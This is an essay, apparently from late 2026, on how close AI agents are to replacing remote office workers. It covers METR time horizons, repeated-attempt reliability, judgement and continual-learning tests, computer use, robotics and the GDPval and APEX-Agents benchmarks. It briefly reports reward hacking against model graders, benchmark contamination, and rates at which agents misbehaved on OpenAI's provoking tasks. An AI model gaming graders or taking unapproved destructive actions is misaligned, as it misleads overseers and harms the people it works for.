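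Ord had raised this possibility himself in 2025, both for agents and for the people METR timed. About half of the human attempts at 90-minute tasks succeeded. With a constant failure rate, only 6% of attempts at twelve-hour tasks would have succeeded, but more than 20% did. People may be better than agents at recovering from mistakes, or the human results may mix stronger and weaker workers.

Running an agent on the same task several times helps to separate these explanations. Researchers measure how often the agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts, which they call pass^*k*. Suppose two agents both have an average success rate of 80%. The first always completes the same four tasks out of every five and always fails the fifth, so its pass^4 is also 80%. The second has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task, so its pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%. An agent's pass^*k* falls as *k* rises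 unless it always succeeds on the tasks it can complete.

Real agents fall between these two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, its average success rate would be 50%, but it would succeed in all four of four attempts on only about 35% of the tasks.

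An employer would much prefer the first agent, because a firm can learn which tasks to give it and check those less closely, while somebody has to check everything the second agent does. Zhao cites a fairly encouraging finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if each run had been independent. However, this consistency may not carry over to firms, because METR repeats exactly the same task and a firm's contracts always differ a little.

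Agents still need shorter tasks to succeed repeatedly. In an analysis that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría found that tasks must be about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than an agent's ordinary horizon for it to have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts. If that ratio still holds, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would have that chance on tasks of between 11 and 12 hours.

The same ratio is evidence against Ord's newer view. If the failure rate were constant, four attempts at a one-hour task would carry the same total risk as one attempt at a four-hour task, and the horizon for four successes would be a quarter of the ordinary one. It is longer than that, so an hour of work in a long task seems to be riskier than an hour in a short one. Either the risk rises as the agent works, or long tasks are harder from the start.

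Zhao's experiments partly support the second explanation. He gave two reasoning models a shorter and a longer version of a task, both with the same opening steps. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on those opening steps when the task had twice as many steps. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to office work. But if the effect is general, giving an agent a whole project at once makes even the first hour of work harder.

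### Objections to the measure

The most important objection is that METR's tasks don't represent most office work. They are self-contained software tasks with precise instructions, and a program can score the results. Office work usually involves other people and has no automatic scoring.

METR agrees, and gives this as one reason an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when scoring covers the whole piece of work. It also found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. An AI system with a 27-hour horizon in software could therefore have a horizon of a few minutes in another kind of work.

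Figures from inside AI companies show that the gap can be large even in technical work. OpenAI published data in November on how its staff use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Results varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

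Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from the same data that extrapolations of METR's chart are badly misleading. His comparison implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, against 26.7 hours by extrapolation. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours; Naam reconstructed it from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so it probably overstates the gap. A more realistic 80% horizon of two and a half hours would still be more than ten times the OpenAI figure.

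Some of the remaining gap may come from tasks that were impossible as assigned, for example because data were missing. If a fifth of a company's requests are impossible, no worker can complete more than 80% of them, however short they are. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but an employer's work will always include some.

Another objection is that METR has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best horizons were between one and four hours, only 14 tasks were in that range. Their topics were public, so a company could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. In January 2026, METR doubled the number of tasks longer than eight hours, but in February METR (2026) warned that the new suite was nearly saturated. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November tasks are meant to address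 this problem.

Many of the human times are also estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid timings. The share is far higher among long tasks. When METR revised its suite in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The same proportional error in all of these estimates would barely affect the trend. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, the horizon is 13.5 hours instead of 27, and models are one doubling, or 3.6 months, behind where they appear to be. An overestimate that grows with the length of the task would be worse because it would make progress look faster than it is. This is quite possible, since METR times people on most of the short tasks but relies on estimates for most of the long ones.

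Even correct times can overstate how long a task takes someone who knows the project. METR says its contractors know much less about it than people who do equivalent work every day, and so take longer. A two-hour task is best understood as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An employee who already knows the code might finish a 27-hour task in much less time, and a firm deciding whether to replace that employee would care about the shorter time.

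Each doubling of the time a task takes humans does not make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming equal steps and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, whereas above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth after GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, came from this easier range. The best models passed 30 minutes in 2025, so the easier range cannot explain the growth since then.

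METR does not report time horizons at a 99% success rate, although many employers would want something like that. METR says this would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short. A few broken tasks would also distort the result, since an agent that fails one task in fifty for reasons beyond its control can never reach 99%. The 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so METR reasonably expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast, but nobody has checked this.

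### Extending the trend to a month of work

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues calculated that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if the trend continued and their results applied to real work. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, which is 6.3 times the present horizon of 27 hours, or 2.7 doublings. On the faster trend, with a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 170 hours in about September 2027.

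The table repeats the calculation for higher success rates, whose starting points come from Ord's formula, and for the older seven-month doubling time.

| Success rate on month-long tasks | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 80% | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 99% | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |

The range of more than four years comes only from the choice of success rate and doubling time. The dates in the later rows are probably too early, because measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's formula implies. If the 80% horizon starts at two and a half hours, the date in the middle row moves from early 2028 to the second half of that year, even with the shorter doubling time.

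All of these dates are extrapolations. According to METR, the suite it was using in March 2026 had no task longer than 30 hours, so nobody has observed how success changes between a few days of work and a month. The doubling time has changed by a factor of about two since the first study and could change again in either direction. The table also applies only to software tasks with checkable answers.

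It is also unclear whether month-long tasks are a single kind of task. Cotra argues that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide, because each action depends on everything before it, but that most month-long software projects can be split into parts, so agents might complete very long projects well before their measured horizon reached a month. She doubts this would work fully, since people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

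Dividing the work also helps only if someone checks the parts. By Ord's formula, an agent with a 27-hour horizon has a 0.5^6.3 chance, or slightly more than 1%, of completing 170 hours of work without a failure. If a person or another agent checked each 27-hour part and sent back the failures, each part would need two attempts on average, and the project would be finished. That assumes the failures are random. If some parts are like the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, the agent will never finish them, and a person will have to do them.

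## Judgement, learning on the job, computer use and manual work

METR's 27-hour time horizon applies to software tasks whose results a program can check, but much of a paralegal's work is of other kinds. A system that replaced a paralegal would need judgement to decide whether a letter is privileged, since lawyers can disagree about that. It would need to learn on the job, as a new paralegal does by finding out how the firm's lawyers like things done. It would also need to use a computer the way people do, to file documents through a court's website, and it would need a body for a few hours a week of manual work, such as carrying exhibits into a hearing.

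### Judgement without a quick check

Models have improved fastest at coding and mathematics largely because developers can use reinforcement learning to train them in these subjects. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. Newsroom America explains that this is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. Choosing a legal strategy has both problems, because the case may last for years and a good strategy can still lose.

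Experts could score the attempts instead, but they are slow. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert needs about 5 to 15 minutes to rate one short argument. At that speed, a million ratings would take 42 to 125 years of full-time work. Another model could do the scoring, but the model in training may then learn to write whatever the grader scores highly, even when it is wrong.

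METR's November update included two tasks that need this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

Even so, newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can be competent enough to clear the bar without being one that METR would want to run. Researchers also can't calculate a doubling time from verdicts like these, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

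The philosophy task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset that METR (2026) had also used in September to test Opus 5.5. Each item is a short text that takes a position, together with a critique of it. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 for strength, correctness, clarity and a few other qualities, and gave it an overall score. The model rates the same critiques, and researchers compare its ratings with the experts'. The idea is that people who disagree about whether a moral theory is true can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is any good.

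One text in the dataset tries to derive a moral duty from plain facts. It argues that Bertie ought to marry Madeline from two premises, that Aunt Dahlia believes he ought to and that all of her beliefs are true. Three experts gave nearly full marks to a critique that finds a hidden moral claim in the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Another critique mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but reporting someone's moral belief is not the same as making a moral claim. The experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated its strength at 0.9 and its correctness at 1.

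A paralegal could make the same mistake by treating a witness's belief that a contract was signed as proof that it was. Cooper and colleagues describe the error as fairly typical, in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without thinking much. Giving models examples to follow made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures. But switching on a model's reasoning mode did not usually improve its ratings, even though reasoning had greatly improved models' results in mathematics and code.

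Those were 2025 models, and scores have risen since. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA, weighted 60%, with tests of decision theory and consistency, weighted 20% each. A model fails on consistency if, for example, it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Because the experts disagree a little, even an ideal judge would score about 85 on LMCA, so the ceiling for the index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

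Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate in about August 2027. Because the index has a maximum score, it can't keep doubling as the coding measure does, so its straight-line rise doesn't show that judgement is improving more slowly than coding. The index relies heavily on one person, since Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. Where two or more people rated an argument, they agreed with each other much more than the models agreed with them, so the ratings probably reflect more than one researcher's taste.

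Tests on research projects show the same weakness in a more practical setting. According to *METR*, an online profile of the organisation, Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning problem, work that would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. But it judged ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Its successor, Mythos 5, solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, METR (2026) found that it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. By November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the text of that assessment, but METR signed off on the final version.

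How much judgement an AI system needs depends on the job. A lawyer decides what to argue and a paralegal mostly carries it out, so replacing the paralegal takes less judgement than replacing the lawyer. The system mainly needs to notice when something is missing or doubtful, and to know when to ask. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps by itself and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, told OpenAI that Astra points out unsupported assumptions in legal work, as a discerning lawyer would. His comment is weak evidence because OpenAI chose it for its launch announcement, but it does concern the kind of judgement a paralegal uses, whereas METR's tasks concern a researcher's judgement.

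### Does the worker get better with practice?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument about learning on the job in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent about 100 hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, such as by tidying transcripts and picking out clips. The models were mediocre at these tasks, as a new employee might be, but he could not coach them as he could an employee. He argues that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise, and that models do none of this from one session to the next.

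He compared it to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays once and leaves at the first mistake. The next student reads the notes on what went wrong and immediately tries to play the piece. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

Suppose a new paralegal's drafts each need 30 minutes of a lawyer's corrections, and this time halves every month. An AI system's drafts need 10 minutes from the start but never improve. The AI is much better in the first week, but the paralegal overtakes it after about seven weeks. Most tests of AI resemble the first week, because the model starts each task with no experience from earlier ones. The AI may improve when its developer releases a new version, but that version will have no more information about this firm.

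One reply to Patel is that a model can keep its experience in its context window, the text it can take in at once. Windows are now long, and models search them well. In one test, a model must reproduce one of eight very similar items scattered through a long conversation. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 96.3% on conversations of about half a million to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding an old instruction is useful, but it is not the same as having learned to do something well. The window also fills up, since a paralegal who reads and writes 20,000 words a day would reach a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, in less than eight working weeks.

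Agents can also write notes. When the context window filled, earlier models usually replaced its contents with a summary, and each summary could lose details such as why a repair had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can now keep notes that carry over from one window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for anything the notes leave out. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature. It helps most with knowledge that people can write down, such as the format a particular judge requires. The agent still has to realise that there is something to look up, whereas an employee who remembers last month's argument with the court clerk does so automatically.

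Notes may cover most of what a new paralegal learns on the job, because much of that is facts about clients, courts and lawyers. They are less help to an editor learning what an audience finds interesting, which is closer to Patel's own case. He had considered long contexts and summaries, but expected them to be brittle outside areas like coding, where the work already exists as text.

Unlike notes, further training changes the model itself. A firm could collect examples of its own good work and train a model on them. But a single law firm may not have enough examples, and someone has to decide which ones are good, which is the scoring problem again. Training on new material can also damage what the model learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

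Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that forgetting is "totally curable". Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Oak Lab, the company Sutton founded with Javed, his former student, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns in advance is an approximation that it must keep updating. Sutton estimates that large language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. His proposed cure builds on continual backpropagation, an algorithm that resets a few little-used parts of a neural network as it trains. When Sutton and his co-authors published the algorithm in 2024, they used it mainly against a related problem, in which networks that train for a long time gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Both founders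 have a company to promote, and the method has not yet been shown to cure forgetting in a large commercial model.

The systems of late 2026 therefore partly meet Patel's objection. They learn quickly within a session, as Astra's results on games without instructions show, and they can carry written knowledge into the next session. But there is little evidence that they get better at a skill over months of practice. A direct test would compare an agent's hundredth week of work at a firm with its first, using the same model throughout.

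Employers may not need AI that learns on the job. Plenty of firms manage with high staff turnover by writing procedures that a newcomer can follow, and agents need such procedures too. If Patel is right about the importance of learning on the job, however, solving the problem would have a sudden effect, because copies of one model could pool what they learned in thousands of firms, while a human employee's experience stays with that employee. Patel expected such a system to become extremely capable quite fast. In 2025 he gave about even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

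### Using a computer through its screen

Nearly all office software displays output on a screen and takes input from a mouse and keyboard, and an agent can use the same interface. The scaffold takes a screenshot and gives it to the model, which replies with an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing text. The scaffold carries out the action and takes another screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished.

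Computer use requires, at a minimum, clicking in the right place. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding small targets in professional software, Astra scored 92.7%. If a task needed 50 such clicks and one miss ruined it, Astra would complete it only about 2% of the time (0.927^50). Real tasks are easier because most buttons are bigger and the agent can see from the next screenshot that it has opened the wrong menu.

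Researchers use OSWorld to measure how well agents complete whole tasks on a computer with ordinary programs. When Xie and colleagues introduced it in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model 12%. The table gives OpenAI's figures for the newer version, OSWorld 2.0, and for two other tests of agents at work.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
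| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% |

Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 does not show that it has reached the human level, even though humans scored the same on the original test, because the tasks are different and the new scores give partial credit. An average of 72.6% could mean that Astra finished nearly three-quarters of the tasks and made no progress on the rest, or that it completed most of every task but finished none. The difference matters a great deal to an employer, since a court will reject a filing with only nine of its ten fields correct. OpenAI also used a subset of tasks that work without internet access, whereas a paralegal has to submit a filing through a live website.

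Speed improved more than the score did. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes a task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forty minutes would not be quick for a person who knows the software, but an employer can run several agents at once and overnight. Astra also completed tasks on websites 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor when used with an updated version of Codex.

Mistakes can be more serious in computer use than in drafting, because an agent with an employee's accounts can send an email or delete a record before anyone checks its work. OpenAI tested for such risks using tasks it had selected to provoke bad behaviour. Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of them, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. An automatic reviewer lowered Astra's rate to 1.8%. OpenAI was testing its own model, and the tasks are harder than normal ones, so the figures are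 better for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent would misbehave in an office.

Using the screen may matter less than it seems, because much software has an interface that lets other programs use it directly. An agent that reads a client database this way does not need to find a button on the screen. Over time, firms can also buy software designed for agents. But that takes money and effort, and a firm cannot redesign websites it does not control, such as a court's. An agent that can use whatever a person uses is easier to adopt, and the idea of a drop-in remote worker depends on this ability.

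### Work that needs a body

The usual estimate of how much work people can do remotely comes from the first months of the pandemic. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used O*NET survey answers to rule out occupations in which, for example, most people work outdoors every day or operating vehicles is very important. They found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. Assuming equal hours, these jobs accounted for 46% of wages, so they paid about 45% more on average than other jobs.

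The 37% is much lower than the 62% of US workers who do knowledge work, presumably because many knowledge workers, such as hospital doctors, have to work in person. It may still overstate what software could take over, because Dingel and Neiman counted nearly all teaching as possible from home, and for many pupils remote lessons were a poor substitute for classroom ones.

Physical skills have lagged partly because of the data. Language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, but there is no comparable record of how hard to grip a bolt. Robots also meet conditions that their training did not include, such as a change in the lighting or an object that weighs less than expected (NYU CDS, *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training*, 2026). Wang and colleagues built a world model, a program that predicts the results of a robot's actions, and it can respond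 to such mismatches while planning. Responding in this way is a physical version of learning on the job, and a robot may need it even more than an office agent does, since no two kitchens or building sites are alike.

Factories are more predictable, but a robot's value there still depends on how much time its failures waste. Suppose a robot picks and packs one part a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift, and succeeds 95% of the time, so it fails 24 times a shift. If a person could fix each failure in two minutes, that would take 48 minutes a shift, so one person could look after ten robots. If each failure stopped the production line for ten minutes, the line would lose four hours a shift, and the factory would be better off without the robot. Picking and packing is also a narrow activity, and the people who do it usually have other tasks.

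### A remote job and the whole economy

An AI system could replace many remote workers without any progress in robotics. It would need to use the employer's software reliably, remember what colleagues had told it, and have enough judgement for the job. AI systems look closest to being good enough at using software, and the amount of judgement required probably varies most between jobs. Some workers could be replaced even if their jobs include a few physical tasks. If a firm's four paralegals each spend three of their forty hours a week at hearings, the firm could give all twelve hours to one of them and replace the other three.

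Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs and the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone therefore do not depend on robots. The 2023 survey's milestones do, and OpenAI's charter probably does too. By Dingel and Neiman's figures, a system that could do every remote job but no other job in full would cover 37% of jobs and 46% of wages, which is less than half of the economy's work by either measure. It could also take over parts of the other 63% of jobs, such as a nurse's charting, but a nurse would still be needed on the ward.

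AI would also take over remote work faster than work that has to be done in person. Once a model can do a remote job, its developer can run as many copies as the available chips allow. The US has roughly 160 million jobs, and about 100 million of them are outside the 37% that Dingel and Neiman classify as doable from home. To replace all of those workers, manufacturers would have to build more than 30 million robots, even if each robot could cover three people's shifts.

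## Tests that compare single pieces of work with a professional's

Most work that people can do from home produces a file, such as a contract, a budget or a set of slides. A direct way to test AI on such work is to give a model and a professional the same assignment and ask another professional which file is better. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, is the best-known test of this kind.

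### How GDPval works

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations for *GDPval* before collecting the tasks. They began with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP, including finance, health care, manufacturing and government. From each sector they generally took the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classified the tasks as digital or not. Workers in the 44 selected occupations, which include lawyers, social workers and film editors, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

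Up to 40% of an occupation's tasks can therefore be of a kind that GDPval doesn't test. For example, it can test a social worker's reports but not their visits to families.

People from these occupations then wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. The writers had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the professional's own finished work. At least three reviewers checked each task. Half of the tasks take a professional four hours or less, but the longest takes 605 hours, or about 15 working weeks.

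The published scores come from a public "gold" set of 220 tasks, five for each occupation. The model does each task three times, and three experts from the occupation grade each result. An expert sees the request, the reference files and two unlabelled deliverables, one from the model and one from the professional. The model wins if the expert judges its work better than the professional's, ties if the two are equally good, and loses otherwise. Each comparison takes more than an hour.

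The experts could sometimes guess which file came from a model. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

As Epoch AI explains, the public leaderboard gives two figures, one for wins alone and one for wins and ties together. The combined figure is easy to misread, because a model that scores 50% is slightly worse than the professional unless there are no ties. Suppose two equally good lawyers compete, and graders prefer each of them 40% of the time and call a tie in the other 20%. Each lawyer's combined score is then 60%.

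Graders also disagree with each other. Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit if only one of them calls a tie. Picking winners by coin toss would have produced 50% agreement.

### From 48% to 85% in seven months

In the first round, graders judged 47.6% of the deliverables from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be at least as good as the professional's. OpenAI designed the test and reports the scores, but its own best model, GPT-5, scored well below Claude, so the test was not obviously biased towards OpenAI. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines the December result for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives the scores from April 2026, apparently the latest OpenAI has published.

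| Model | Date of score | Wins and ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

GDPval scores may not be able to rise much further. Pairs of graders agreed about 71% of the time, which is roughly what we would expect if each grader independently picked the wrong winner 18% of the time. At that error rate, a model whose work was always better would win only 82% of comparisons. This rough calculation ignores ties, and graders probably make fewer mistakes when one file is clearly better. Still, it suggests that GDPval can no longer distinguish well between the best models.

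Some of the early success may have come from how the files looked. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 45–48% of comparisons when the deliverable was a PDF, spreadsheet or slides, but only 14% when it was plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that Claude was particularly good at formatting and layout. However, the plain-text tasks come from different occupations and may be harder for other reasons.

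For models newer than GPT-5.5, the main source is GDPval-AA, an automated version of GDPval run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It uses OpenAI's tasks, but a language model judges the work, which is much faster and cheaper than paying experts. It compares models with each other instead of with a professional and converts the results into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often each will win, but a rating by itself doesn't show how often a model matches a professional.

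Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Astra would be expected to win about 44% of comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol (1/(1 + 10^(45/400))). This is surprising because Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the firm's other tests of office work. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, so it may have been just as able but stopped improving its files sooner.

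According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), the newer model scored five points higher than GPT-6 Sol on GDPval-AA, a gain the firm considered significant. This result is harder to interpret because it is unclear what scale the points are on. They are probably not Elo points, since a five-point Elo lead means winning only 50.7% of the time.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GDPval-AA from its main index and made private tests the majority of the index for the first time. It kept its own AA-Briefcase, which it describes as a private test on projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The firm still runs GDPval-AA separately, but its November article on GPT-6.2 Astra, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), does not discuss a GDPval-AA score for the model.

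An automated judge is less reliable than an expert, though perhaps not by much. OpenAI built one for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The judge agreed with experts less often about the work of OpenAI's better models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own writing. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those that require finding music online.

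### How much time a person saves

Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 for professional knowledge work* repeats a claim that the model produces GDPval deliverables more than eleven times as fast as professionals. That figure covers only the model's working time, not the time someone needs to read the result and redo it if it isn't good enough.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the total for a person who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the model has failed:

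expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's time, *R* is the time to review its work, *w* is the rate of acceptable results and *H* is the time a person needs without AI. On average a person needed 404 minutes and a review took 109. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as a person, so it needed about 4.5 minutes, and its *w* was 39.0%. The expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

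This saves the person 44 minutes, so the work goes 1.12 times as fast rather than 90 times as fast. The cost falls from $361 to about $307, nearly all of which is still the person's pay.

The table repeats the calculation for other models. GPT-5.2's model time comes from the claim that it works eleven times as fast, and GPT-5.5 is assumed to take the same time. Both rows use the review time from 2025.

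| Model | *w* | Model time (minutes) | Expected total (minutes) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1 | 464 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 4.5 | 360 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 37 | 263 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 37 | 207 | 2.0 |
| A perfect, instant model | 100% | 0 | 109 | 3.7 |

GPT-4o made people slower because they spent nearly two hours reviewing work they usually had to redo. A model as fast as GPT-5 saves time only if *w* is above 28%, which is (4.5 + 109)/404.

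The last row shows the limit that review time puts on the speedup. Even with a perfect model, a person who spends 109 minutes checking a 404-minute task can't become more than 3.7 times as fast. For GPT-5.5, eliminating every remaining failure would save another 61 minutes per task. Making its work easy enough to check in half the time would save almost as much, 55 minutes.

The formula's result depends a lot on what counts as acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues define *w* as the share of deliverables that graders preferred to the professional's. The 39.0% figure probably includes ties, since AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Thinking Beats Experts in 70.9% of Professional Tasks* gives GPT-5's wins and ties as 38.8%. Either way, under the formula, a person discards any deliverable that is worse than the professional's, even if it is good enough to use.

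Many of GPT-5's losing deliverables were good enough. When other experts reviewed them, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases they thought the model's work was better than the professional's. They rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If a firm redid only those, GPT-5's *w* would rise from 39% to about 82%, and the speed-up from 1.12 to 2.2. The formula gives a smaller change for switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

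The review time may also be too high. It comes from experts seeing a task for the first time, whereas a manager who assigned the work already knows what it should contain. And the formula leaves out the time many firms spend reviewing a professional's work. If every human deliverable needed the same 109-minute review, GPT-5's speed-up would be 1.20.

The estimate for repeated attempts is probably too optimistic. If a person asks GPT-5 again after each failure and never takes over, the expected time is (*M* + *R*)/*w*, or 291 minutes, and the speed-up is 1.39. The formula holds only if each attempt has the same chance of success. METR found that GPT-5 failed some software tasks every time, and a person with such a task would go on reviewing failures until they gave up. However, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people can improve their instructions after a failure, which would make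 later attempts better.

### Banking, law and consulting across several applications

A GDPval request comes with the files the model needs. In an office, the information is more often spread over emails, shared folders and spreadsheets, and finding it is part of the job. Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, built APEX-Agents to test whether agents can do this. According to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, agents have to complete tasks that take several hours in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, using real tools from Google's office suite. One task might require an agent to find a price in a spreadsheet, check it against a contract and then correct a memo.

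These were the best scores in late September 2026:

| Model | Score on APEX-Agents |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% ± 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% ± 4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% ± 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.8% ± 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% ± 5.1 |

The margins of error are too wide to say which of the top two is better, and the scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Models do worse on Mercor's similar test for accountants, where the best score was 61.8%. The leaderboards have no score for human professionals, so it is unclear how 75.5% compares with what a good junior banker would get.

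Mercor has a commercial interest in these results because it benefits if AI companies believe that its tasks are important and that their models still need to improve at them. If the companies buy similar tasks from Mercor and train on them, scores on APEX-Agents could rise faster than models' ability to do office work in general.

The same problem arises whenever a test's tasks are public, as GDPval's gold set has been since 2025. Some evidence of its size comes from Mercor, which wrote new questions for BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.5% on the original test and 60.5% on the extended version, and Sonnet 5.5 fell from 86.6% to 73.0%. Mercor's questions may just be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had trained on the old ones. But it is a reason to doubt that GPT-5.5, which scored 84.9% on GDPval, would score as high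 on 220 new tasks.

### What a finished file leaves out

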